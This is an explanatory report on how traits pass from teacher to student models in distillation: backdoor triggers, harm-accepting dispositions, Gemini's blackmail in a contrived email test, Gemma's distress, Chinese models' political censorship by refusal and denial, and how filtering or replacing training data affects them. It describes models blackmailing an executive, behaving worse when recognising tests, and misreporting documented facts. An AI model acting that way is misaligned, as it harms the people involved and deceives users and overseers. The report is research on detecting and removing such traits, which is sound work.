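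In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained versions of one model to accept or avoid harm to people when pursuing a business goal, then had them answer science and reasoning questions. To remove differences in prompt selection, they kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly, so each student saw the same ones. When the students later faced decisions that put people at risk, a Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases, compared with 31.0 per cent for one taught by the harm-accepting teacher. For students based on IBM's Granite, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 per cent.

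In this experiment the disposition must have passed through the answers. When Tang and Yen excluded the divergence tokens (about 2 per cent of tokens) from training, the gap between Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points and the gap between Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. The Granite result is also better evidence of transfer between families than the Llama-to-Qwen test, although teachers based on a Mistral model had much weaker effects and produced little difference between Granite students.

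### An audit of the surviving records

Keyword filters can miss destructive plans that use other words. Dang and colleagues therefore asked another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to flag any plan that even hinted at disposing of something, and to flag it if unsure. In a small check, it caught all five destructive plans that contained no filtered keyword and passed all three harmless ones. It then removed one record out of a reported 1,200, a plan to purge old session data. (The total of 1,200 matches the three sets before keyword filtering, which left about 436 records.)

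The audit did not reduce transfer. The average rate of destructive first actions rose from 35.5 per cent before the audit to 41.8 per cent after it. The whole increase came from one student, whose rate rose from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent when the researchers retrained it without the removed record. Small changes in training can evidently alter the result a great deal, so this increase does not show that the record had been protecting the student.

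An auditor could instead estimate how much each training example contributes to a trait, regardless of how the example is worded. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested this on animal preferences in a small Qwen model. Removing the most influential data worked well against a preference for dogs but less well against one for elephants. The method also requires the auditor to know which trait to look for.

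### A habit that depended on a trigger

Dang and colleagues also trained three teachers to be destructive only when a certain phrase appeared. The teachers chose destruction first in 18.4, 34.8 and 64.4 per cent of trials with the phrase, and in 6.0, 11.6 and 7.4 per cent without it. Their students did not inherit this conditional habit, as adding the phrase changed their rates by only −0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 percentage points.

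The students may have failed to learn the habit because their teachers were weakly trained in it. Only half of the teachers' training examples showed destructive behaviour, and two of the three teachers still usually chose another action when the phrase appeared. A habit this weak may leave too little trace in ordinary records for a student to learn.

Teachers with a stronger triggered habit can also fail to pass it on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers that refused between 98.5 and 100 per cent of requests containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused 1.7 per cent of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2 per cent for untrained models. Copying the teachers' weights would copy the backdoor too, but their ordinary text contains little evidence of it for a student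 to learn from.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its written answers. Suppose the backdoor raises the probability of a refusal word on ordinary prompts from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. A few hundred written answers might never include the word, but a student that sees the probabilities can learn from the shift on every prompt. When Mansurov and colleagues trained students on probabilities for ordinary questions, one refused 85.5 per cent of triggered requests. That trigger combined common words, which could also appear separately in the training data. With an invented word as the trigger, the same model refused 41.5 per cent.

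Text alone can pass on a triggered habit if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number lists the teacher generated. Students trained on 90,000 lists and the teacher's probabilities answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. A student trained only on the numbers first showed the habit after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate peaked at 17.0 per cent. Dang and colleagues used a far smaller dataset, so their failed transfer doesn't rule out the same effect at a larger scale.

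A student can also learn a triggered habit directly from training data that contains the trigger. In Sumit, Rahman and colleagues' *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), 150 of 3,000 training prompts ended with a rare string that made the teacher refuse. Llama students learned to refuse when they saw the string, but so did students trained without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the same 150 refusals. A small Qwen student learned to refuse selectively in response to the string only when trained with a teacher. A backdoor found in both a teacher and its student therefore shows inheritance only if a student trained on the same prompts without that teacher lacks it.

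## Blackmail, date confusion and distress passed on from Gemini and Gemma models

Researchers gave the teachers in the deletion and harm-avoidance experiments their dispositions, but Google's Gemini models have unwanted habits that nobody planted. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a June 2026 paper from a team at Google DeepMind, found that deleting examples of such a habit from the training data does surprisingly little to remove it. For two habits, replacing a teacher's answers to a few hundred training prompts removed the habit, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

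### Three unwanted habits

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the stage after pretraining in which a developer trains a model on example prompts and answers until it behaves like an assistant. Another model often writes the answers, so SFT can also be a form of distillation. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The scores were very similar across a range of safety tests, which gave the team a reason to study this stage. Google DeepMind warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also cannot show how much of the result came from pretraining alone, which a reader asked about.

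The first habit is date confusion, which means expressing doubt that the year is 2026. The team gave Gemini 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often its answer or reasoning expressed this doubt. The blackmail test, which the team calls highly contrived, puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails reveal an executive's affair, which the model could threaten to expose. To test for distress, which the team calls negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong. Another language model graded the replies in all three tests.

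Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) developed the original distress test in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated each reply from 0 to 10, where 1 or 2 is a slightly anxious apology and 10 is an incoherent breakdown. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, over 70 per cent of the longest conversations contained distress rated 5 or more. The figure was below 1 per cent for every model from outside Google. Gemma's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a tester who stopped after one question would have seen little distress.

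Soligo and colleagues traced Gemma's distress to its chat training. They tested the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo by having each continue replies that had not yet become emotional. Gemma's chat version produced strong distress in 6 per cent of its continuations, compared with 2 per cent for pretrained Gemma and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo.

### Changing the teacher but not the prompts

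To isolate the teacher's influence, the DeepMind team varied only the answers the students trained on. A comparison between Gemini and another company's model cannot isolate that influence, because the two models also differ in their pretraining and prompts. Every student started as the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash and trained on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the SFT data of OLMo 3, an open model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set of answers, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each. The fourth set was the original answers in OLMo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

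Blackmail and date confusion persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not in the one trained on OLMo's original answers. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores also moved toward their teachers' scores. But the students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and resorted to blackmail more often.

A low blackmail score can also reflect a lack of skill, since

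P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmail, having noticed it).

OLMo almost never noticed the opportunity, so its clean record is weak evidence of a good disposition. The Gemini student trained on OLMo's answers is more informative because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but was the least likely to use it after noticing. This training had therefore changed its disposition.

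Distress depended more on the SFT prompts than on the teacher. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, and with OLMo's prompts it hardly varied between teachers.

To find out which answers mattered, the team first mixed Gemini's and OLMo's answers at random in various proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail rose less regularly and appeared with fewer of Gemini's answers in the mix. The researchers then used a grader model to sort prompts by the content of their answers. Of the 10,000 prompts, 540 had an answer from at least one of the two models that involved role-play, and 734 had one that mentioned a date. They tested the role-play group for its effect on blackmail and the date group for its effect on date confusion, and the result was the same for both.

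| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Effect on the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Appears |
| None (prompts deleted) | OLMo's | Almost no change (absent) |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | Disappears |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Almost no change (present) |

A simplified calculation shows how replacement can succeed where deletion fails. Suppose that a student's behaviour in a role-play situation is a weighted average of what its training answers suggest. Let xᵢ be 1 if a teacher with the habit wrote answer i and 0 if another teacher did, and let wᵢ be larger for prompts that resemble the situation. The student's tendency is then

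b = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If each of the 540 role-play prompts has a weight of 1 and each of the other 9,460 has a weight of 0.02, the two groups total 540 and about 189. When Gemini writes every answer, b is 1. Deleting the role-play prompts leaves b at 189/189, or 1, because Gemini wrote all the remaining answers. Replacing the role-play answers instead lowers b to 189/(540 + 189), or 0.26. If Gemini writes only the role-play answers, b is 0.74.

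The weights are invented, and the average predicts a straight-line response to random mixing, which fits date confusion better than blackmail. The average also assumes that Gemini's ordinary answers, even those without role-play or dates, favour the habit at least a little, and how they could do so is the point in dispute.

### Rival explanations

The DeepMind team started with seven possible reasons why filtering failed. For blackmail and date confusion, using the same prompts throughout ruled out several of them. If pretraining had made the habits inevitable, or if the prompts had caused them, training on OLMo's answers to those prompts should have produced them too. The same is true if the prompts had left some situations uncovered and the student had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

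A gap in OLMo's training prompts could still well explain the distress. The prompts may contain little that resembles a user who rejects every answer, in which case each model would fall back on its own pretraining. That would fit the finding that pretrained Gemini ended up more distressed than pretrained OLMo after training on the same data. Alternatively, Gemini's usual SFT prompts may provoke frustrated answers that OLMo's do not. The team did not test which explanation was right.

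For the other two habits, mild examples may have escaped the filter. A story in which Gemini enthusiastically plays a scheming character contains no blackmail of a real person, but it could teach the student to play along with whatever drama a prompt sets up. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it is prone to role-play. That would explain why the role-play answers have so much influence, but deleting all of them changed little, so other answers must encourage the habit as well. One such group was the answers to 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, chosen because Gemini or OLMo had refused them. These prompts made up less than 1 per cent of the data, but using Gemini's answers for them and OLMo's for the rest raised the blackmail rate. For date confusion, only the date prompts had a larger effect than the number of replaced answers would predict.

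Another possibility is that training on thousands of Gemini's answers teaches the student the whole persona of an assistant that would write them, including habits that the answers never show. Deleting the answers about dates would then achieve little, because the remaining answers would still teach the same persona. The smooth effect of random mixing fits this account, though the team considers that only mild evidence. The simplest version, in which the student learns a single overall "Gemini" quality, fits the results poorly because the three habits responded differently to the same changes.

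The team also considered subliminal learning as an explanation. It works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, so the team counts the result as evidence against that explanation. Tests by Blank and colleagues support this reasoning. They trained Qwen students on number lists from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on lists from Qwen teachers, using teachers that favoured cats, dogs or tigers. Across the six combinations, students named the teacher's favourite animal at most 1.3 percentage points more often than the untrained model did, and four of them named it less often.

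Different starting weights don't completely rule out subliminal learning, as the weak transfer between unrelated Pythia models showed. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) links stronger transfer to larger amounts of filtered data. The two Gemini models also come from the same company and may have learned from much of the same text, which could give them similar internal structures. The results with Kimi and GLM are better evidence because those teachers came from other companies.

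### Tests with open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the DeepMind experiments because Google has not released the pretrained Gemini models. In 2026 Arthur Conmy ran a similar study with models that anyone can download. Conmy took 20,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, had a Gemma model answer them and trained student models from other companies on the answers. The study covered distress and blackmail, and also political censorship passed on by a Qwen teacher. Conmy's published files, *hereditary weights*, include 77 adapters and merged models, so other researchers can check the results.

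For distress, the teacher was the same large Gemma 3 model that had scored so high in Soligo and colleagues' tests, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model with nine billion weights. Before training, a grader removed every example it rated 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion, which was 1,011 of the 20,000. The student's average rating was still 0.68, higher than that of a student trained on answers from Llama 3.1.

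Conmy then combined three passes of the grader and removed the 1,988 examples that any of them flagged. The average fell only to 0.63, within the normal variation between training runs. Nearly all of the extra examples were borderline, and 93 per cent never rated above 2 in any pass. If mild examples caused the distress, they were too mild for this grader to flag.

Conmy also tested whether the student was distressed because it had learned to identify as Gemma, a model it might associate with distress from pretraining. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as distressed. This counts against an explanation based on the model's name, though the student could still have inferred a persona from Gemma's style.

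These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's finding that distress hardly depended on the teacher. DeepMind's teachers may have differed too little to produce an effect, whereas Gemma 3 is an unusually distressed teacher, more so than the Gemini models that Soligo and colleagues tested. Or DeepMind's comparison may have missed an effect as small as the one Conmy measured. Most of that increase came from replies rated 1 or 2, far milder than the teacher's breakdowns.

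The blackmail results were closer to DeepMind's. Conmy used a version of the test in which the agent's instructions conflict with the company's plans. The teacher, a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model, blackmailed almost every time. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight chat model from Nvidia.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7 |
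| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8 |
| Role-play prompts deleted (4.2 per cent of the data) | 26.2 |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen instead | 8.7 |

The trained student's rate combines three training runs, which ranged from 21 to 31 per cent. Replacing 844 answers with ones from a Qwen chat model that blackmailed in only 2 per cent of trials undid about four fifths of the increase, while deleting the prompts for those answers undid none of it. Blackmail did not pass on to a smaller student, the pretrained Qwen model from the distress experiment, whose rate stayed at 0 to 1 per cent. This student engaged with the scenario, and in one trial it set the emails about the affair aside as a personal matter, so a lack of skill is not an obvious explanation. A three-billion-weight Llama model also showed almost no blackmail, but it often wrote gibberish, so its result is weak evidence about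 inheritance.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also found that planted preferences crossed model families despite filtering, although Conmy suspects that the filters missed text indirectly linked to those preferences.

In these experiments, replacing an answer meant having another model answer the prompt afresh. Rewording the old answers may not be enough. Tang and Yen took answers from teachers that either accepted or avoided harm to people, and had three other models paraphrase them before training students on them. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often than the harm-accepting teacher's. But when they replaced the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's, the student avoided harm more often, with no significant loss of accuracy.

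Replacement is also difficult because a developer must work out which prompts matter, and a link between role-play and blackmail is easier to see afterwards than to predict. The new teacher may also introduce its own flaws.

A developer can instead correct the student after training. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, using 280 pairs of replies to puzzles, one calm and one not. The share of highly distressed replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, without harming the model's mathematics or reasoning. Tang and Yen used a similar method with general safety data, but it worked less completely. Harm avoidance in a Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 28.1 to 65.5 per cent, while a student of the unmodified teacher reached 72.5 per cent after the same training.

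### Filtering the training data of OLMo

Deleting training examples can also fail to remove much more ordinary habits. Rosser and Lee trained an adapter for a seven-billion-weight OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of its usual SFT data. They studied habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning politically liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they scored every example by its likely influence, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained the adapter. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, helped supervise the project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

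Removing targeted training examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the most influential 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say it less. Stripping all bold markers from the training answers did not reduce the model's use of bold type either. The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering did reduce.

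Poor scoring methods might have explained these failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a flaw with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Bad examples removed (%) | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
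|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random choice | 50.3 | 13.9 |
| Estimated influence on the weights | 70.8 | 12.2 |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Simple classifier on activations | 76.4 | 2.7 |
| Language model as judge | 97.3 | 0.0 |

At least two of the methods could therefore remove a flaw that came from a distinct set of examples. The ordinary habits seem to have had a different origin. When Rosser and Lee trained OLMo only on coding problems, most of the habits appeared anyway. They favor the explanation that OLMo had already been trained on assistant-like text in a stage between pretraining and SFT, and had learned the habits there as part of an assistant's character. Almost any assistant training would then bring them out. Even before any SFT, starting a reply with "Okay," brought out several of them.

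Refusal did not appear after training on coding problems alone, but it appeared when the researchers added the examples their methods had linked to it. SFT therefore seems to have taught refusal through particular examples, which a filter can find. SFT also seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering did not remove that habit, which is harder to explain. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for this habit, when Rosser and Lee started from a model that had not gone through the intermediate stage.

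The shortened training makes the results less certain. Only 49 per cent of the adapted model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98 per cent for the published OLMo. Some apparent changes in habits may come from differences in how well the models had learned to answer at all.

The explanation for OLMo cannot fully account for Gemini. If any assistant training brought out blackmail and date confusion, OLMo's answers would have brought them out as well as Gemini's did. So when a developer's filter fails, the habit may have been in the model before SFT, in which case changing the teacher may not help. Or it may be spread thinly across one teacher's answers, in which case another teacher's answers to the right prompts can remove it.

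### Informal reports and automated graders

The DeepMind team calls its results preliminary and published them in an informal update, mostly as graphs. The design still supports a causal conclusion, because students with the same starting weights and prompts differed only in the answers they trained on. A grader that flags too many replies would tend to raise all the students' scores, so it would not easily create a difference between them. Wrongly flagged replies matter more for estimates of how common a habit is. In its earlier study of 50,000 user prompts, Google DeepMind cautioned that many of the replies its graders flagged were probably false positives.

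Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. Conmy tested eleven Google models for date confusion, using 64 documents per model, and found none, even in the finished Gemini 3 Flash. But a model that showed date confusion in 4.6 per cent of its replies would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing none in 64 replies. Conmy could not tell whether the behaviour was absent or the test too weak, and left date confusion out of the replication.

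Graders agree fairly well about distress. When Soligo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 260 replies again, its ratings correlated with Claude's at 0.79, and 78 per cent were within one point. Random errors of a point or so largely cancel out over thousands of replies, so graders can detect even the small differences that Conmy measured. But averaging does not remove a bias that the graders share. If both mistake profuse apology for distress, they will give high distress scores to a student model that has picked up only Gemma's apologetic manner.

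Measures of distress can also disagree. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) compares graders' ratings with a model's own reports and with signals in its activations. All of these measures moved towards distress when users rejected the model's work, but they peaked in different situations. After a turn intended to let the model recover, graders no longer detected frustration, but the model's own reports were still negative. A grader's rating measures the emotion expressed in a reply and cannot settle whether the model has anything like a feeling.

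A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse in such cases because it took the test to be about strategic ability. A model prone to role-play could likewise treat the affair in the blackmail test as a plot device and blackmail someone because the story seems to call for it. Nemotron's blackmail rate of 26 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, but the fall to 8.7 per cent on the same test is still good evidence that the role-play answers mattered.

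## Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models and their derivatives

The political censorship in Chinese models appears to be deliberate, unlike Gemini's blackmail or Gemma's distress. Chinese developers train models to refuse to discuss, evade or misreport subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the status of Taiwan. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 partly to training under state-imposed constraints. The American search company Perplexity still considered the censorship a flaw. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship.

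The censorship can also affect nonpolitical work. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Eight Chinese models produced only 18 such refusals in 23,736 attempts, and a filter in the provider's service may have caused them.

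Unlike censorship in the weights, such a filter doesn't affect people who download the model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. The experiments could not separate the effects of filters from those of the weights, but the gap also appeared in open-weight models.

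### Refusals, denials and omissions

Counting refusals misses most of R1's censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

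In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) built a test that measures refusals, denials and omissions separately. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer each five times. They kept 100 questions with especially inaccurate answers, 10 for development and 90 for the test. To decide what a good answer should contain, they extracted facts from 20 GPT-4.1-mini answers to each question, kept those that appeared at least three times and had another model verify them. This left more than 1,500 facts.

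A grader model first decides whether a reply is a refusal. If it isn't, the grader marks each fact as mentioned, omitted or contradicted. For example, if a question has 20 facts and a reply mentions five, contradicts four and omits the other 11, its denial rate is 20 per cent and its omission rate is 55 per cent. A refusal doesn't count as denying any facts, so a low denial rate is reassuring only if the refusal rate is also low.

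The test overstates how often Qwen misleads people about these subjects, because the researchers chose questions that it often answered falsely. The list of facts also reflects what an American model would include in an answer.

Qwen sometimes answered the questions correctly, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain its failures. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights on general examples of honesty. The share of facts that appeared across ten answers per question rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The examples included nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the model must already have contained those facts.

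Results also depend on the language of the questions. In its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the US standards institute NIST measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agreed with. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most censored Chinese model NIST had tested. NIST belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but the academic studies also found political censorship in Chinese models.

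### DeepSeek-R1 and its official students

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from it using about 800,000 examples. Four started as Qwen models and two as Llama models from the American company Meta. Naseh and colleagues tested all six and several related models on their 10,030 prompts.

| Model | Relation to R1 | Prompts censored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 100 |
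| DeepSeek-V3 | Contributed to R1's training | 13.4 |
| Four Qwen students | Distilled from R1 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Two Llama students | Distilled from R1 | 0.15 and 0.25 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Separate reasoning model | 0.13 (clear refusals only) |
| R1 1776 (Perplexity) | R1 retrained to remove censorship | 0 |

R1's censorship rate is 100 per cent because the researchers kept only prompts that it censored. The models distilled from R1 each censored between 15 and 30 prompts, most of them about Tiananmen Square.

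A likely reason for the low rates is that DeepSeek's distillation data contained few censored answers. Student models learn to censor easily when the data does contain them. Naseh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other prompts about Taiwan, and some of the censorship spread to other subjects. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

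Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, nevertheless found extensive political refusals in the 70-billion-weight Llama student, which had the lowest rate in the table. Their program gets a model to list subjects it avoids, then tests each subject with six requests and counts it as refused if the model refuses at least half of them. The student refused subjects including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. The original Llama-3.3-70B answered requests on these subjects, so the student's refusals came from DeepSeek's training.

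Differences in method explain part of this conflict. Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that a model refuses, while Naseh and colleagues averaged results over a fixed set of prompts, about 90 per cent of them from Reddit and Twitter. A search can find a narrow pattern of refusals that barely affects such an average. But both teams asked about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, so some of the conflict remains. Casademunt and colleagues excluded the same student from their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because of its Llama base. The student therefore seems to have inherited some of R1's censorship in a much weaker form.

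Censorship in the Qwen students could also come from their base models, since Alibaba trains its own models to censor. There is no sign of this, as the Qwen and Llama students censor at similar rates, but a small difference would be hard to detect when the rates are so low.

### R1 1776 and its quantized version

Perplexity made R1 1776 by identifying about 300 censored subjects and fine-tuning R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them. In the company's own test on 1,000 prompts, reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, R1 censored about 85 per cent of sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none. Naseh and colleagues also found no refusals or stock answers in R1 1776's replies to their prompts.

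Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's replies to 600 prompts with those the original R1 gave after the researchers bypassed its censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original's reply more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one case, GPT-4.1 found that R1 1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The comparisons suggest that the retraining made R1 less accurate on some of the subjects it was meant to uncensor, though they don't give an error rate.

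The correction may also have worked less well in Chinese. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) describes tests of Perplexity's free version in March 2025. In English, it handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than R1. Its Chinese answers were largely unchanged, and still included the claim that Taiwan had always been part of China and praise for the government's record in Xinjiang.

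Quantization may have contributed to such results. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 1776 and an 8-bit copy of it. The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive subjects in both English and Chinese, while the 16-bit original refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running the quantized version, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one during development. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

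This is surprising, because quantized copies usually behave much like their parents. Suppose the stored values are 0.01 apart and the correction raised each weight by 0.002. About four in five weights would round to the same value as before the correction, and the rest would round to a value 0.01 higher. The average change would still be 0.002, so rounding adds noise to the correction but doesn't cancel it. If rounding alone brought the censorship back, the retraining had probably left the model close to refusing. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

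The model's lineage is also uncertain. Rager and colleagues describe it as a retrained version of the Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, in which case the quantized copy could have reverted to that model's censorship. But Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* describes it as distilled from R1 1776, in which case the refusals should not have come from either the teacher or an ordinary Llama base. The quantized copy skipped its reasoning and refused in the same words as the original R1, which suggests that it inherited something from DeepSeek's weights or text, whichever description is right.

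### Censorship passed on through ordinary answers

The evidence from R1's distilled models doesn't settle whether a student can pick up censorship from answers that have nothing to do with China. Conmy tested this in the study that also covered Gemma's distress and blackmail. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model that denied about 44 per cent of the facts in Casademunt and colleagues' 90 test questions.

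The pretrained Qwen3.5-9B already showed considerable censorship, so Conmy could not have told whether censorship in a student made from it came from the teacher. Conmy instead used the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, which denied about 1 per cent of the facts, and trained it on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Conmy removed the four examples that a classifier flagged as China-related, but the student still denied about 35 per cent of the facts after training.

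Conmy then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the general data. One version used Qwen's answers to these prompts, and the other used answers from Google's Gemma 3, which is more honest about these subjects.

| Llama's training data | Documented facts denied (approximate %) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Qwen's general answers, without the flagged examples | 35 |
| Qwen's general answers and Qwen's answers about China | 48 |
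| Qwen's general answers and Gemma's answers about China | 5 |

The students in the last two rows trained on the same prompts, so the difference between 48 and 5 per cent came from the 660 answers about China, which made up 3 per cent of the data. As with blackmail, supplying better answers worked where deleting examples had not. If a student's denial rate were a simple weighted average of the rates implied by its training answers, the fall from 35 to 5 per cent would mean that each answer about China counted about 180 times as much as a general one.

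It is less clear how Qwen's general answers passed on the habit. Some denials may be ordinary errors, because training a pretrained model to answer questions makes it assert more, and a small model gets many facts wrong. But the student that also learned from Gemma's answers denied only about 5 per cent, close to Conmy's honest baselines, so ordinary errors are unlikely to explain most of the 35 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because that student had also seen accurate answers about China.

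The classifier may have been too narrow because it only covered material about China. Conmy notes that early follow-up work points to more general political content as a possible cause. For example, Qwen's answers about protests or governments elsewhere could teach a student model to defer to official accounts. If so, a broader filter might work.

Qwen's style might also have led the student to take on the persona of a Chinese assistant and give the answers it associated with one. Conmy removed the teacher's name in a test of distress in Gemma's student, so the result does not settle whether this happened. Subliminal learning is a less likely cause, because the teacher and student come from different model families.

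Casademunt and colleagues found a related effect by accident. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on standard general chat examples made it more truthful about the sensitive subjects, but fine-tuning it on DeepSeek's answers to the same prompts made it less truthful. They compared the datasets on only the ten development questions, and Qwen3 already censored its answers before this training. Even so, the result supports the idea that a censored teacher's ordinary answers can affect how a student treats censored subjects.

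Given these findings, the low censorship rates of the official models distilled from R1 look less reassuring. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock replies, so a model that reasoned at length and then denied a documented fact could have passed their test. The type of data may also explain the difference. R1's fine-tuning data was largely logic, reasoning and programming, which may contain less information about how to treat political subjects than Qwen's answers to general prompts.

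### How far the corrections reached

R1 1776 was one of 285 fine-tunes of R1 listed on Hugging Face in November 2025. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page listed 25 derivatives: 12 quantized copies, 11 fine-tunes, an adapter and a merge. These could inherit the correction, but the quantized Llama version shows that this can't be assumed. Models already made from R1 kept any censorship they had inherited unless their developers removed it.

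Microsoft separately repaired R1, using about 350,000 examples on subjects with reported biases and 110,000 on safety and refusals. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the new model answered 99.3 per cent of 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages, the same as R1 1776, and its answers were more relevant. (The page uses "blocked", evidently in error for "unblocked".) But few people seem to have used the model. Its page showed 284 downloads in a month, compared with 57,030 for R1 1776, although the counts may cover different months. According to the *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, as of January 2026 no provider had served the model since 12 December 2025.

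Other developers may want different censorship rather than less. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) describes what appeared to be a version of R1 adapted by the Indian company Ola. The model answered questions about China that R1 refuses, but replied that criticism of Narendra Modi's government was beyond its abilities.

DeepSeek has little reason to remove a disposition that it trained on purpose, and its newer models still show signs of it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests based on harmless claims but only 18 per cent of those based on claims critical of China. This gap was below 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models tested. Perplexity's retraining of R1 does not affect V4 or models built on V4, so anyone who wants an uncensored version of these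 models has to repeat the work.

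## How OpenAI traced a verbal habit through successive GPT models

Researchers who studied censorship in R1's descendants had to work from the models' answers and whatever DeepSeek and Perplexity chose to publish. OpenAI had much more evidence when its own models began to mention goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company traced the habit from users' conversations to a reward used in training. The next model, GPT-5.5, still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone knew the cause.

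### From a word count to a reward

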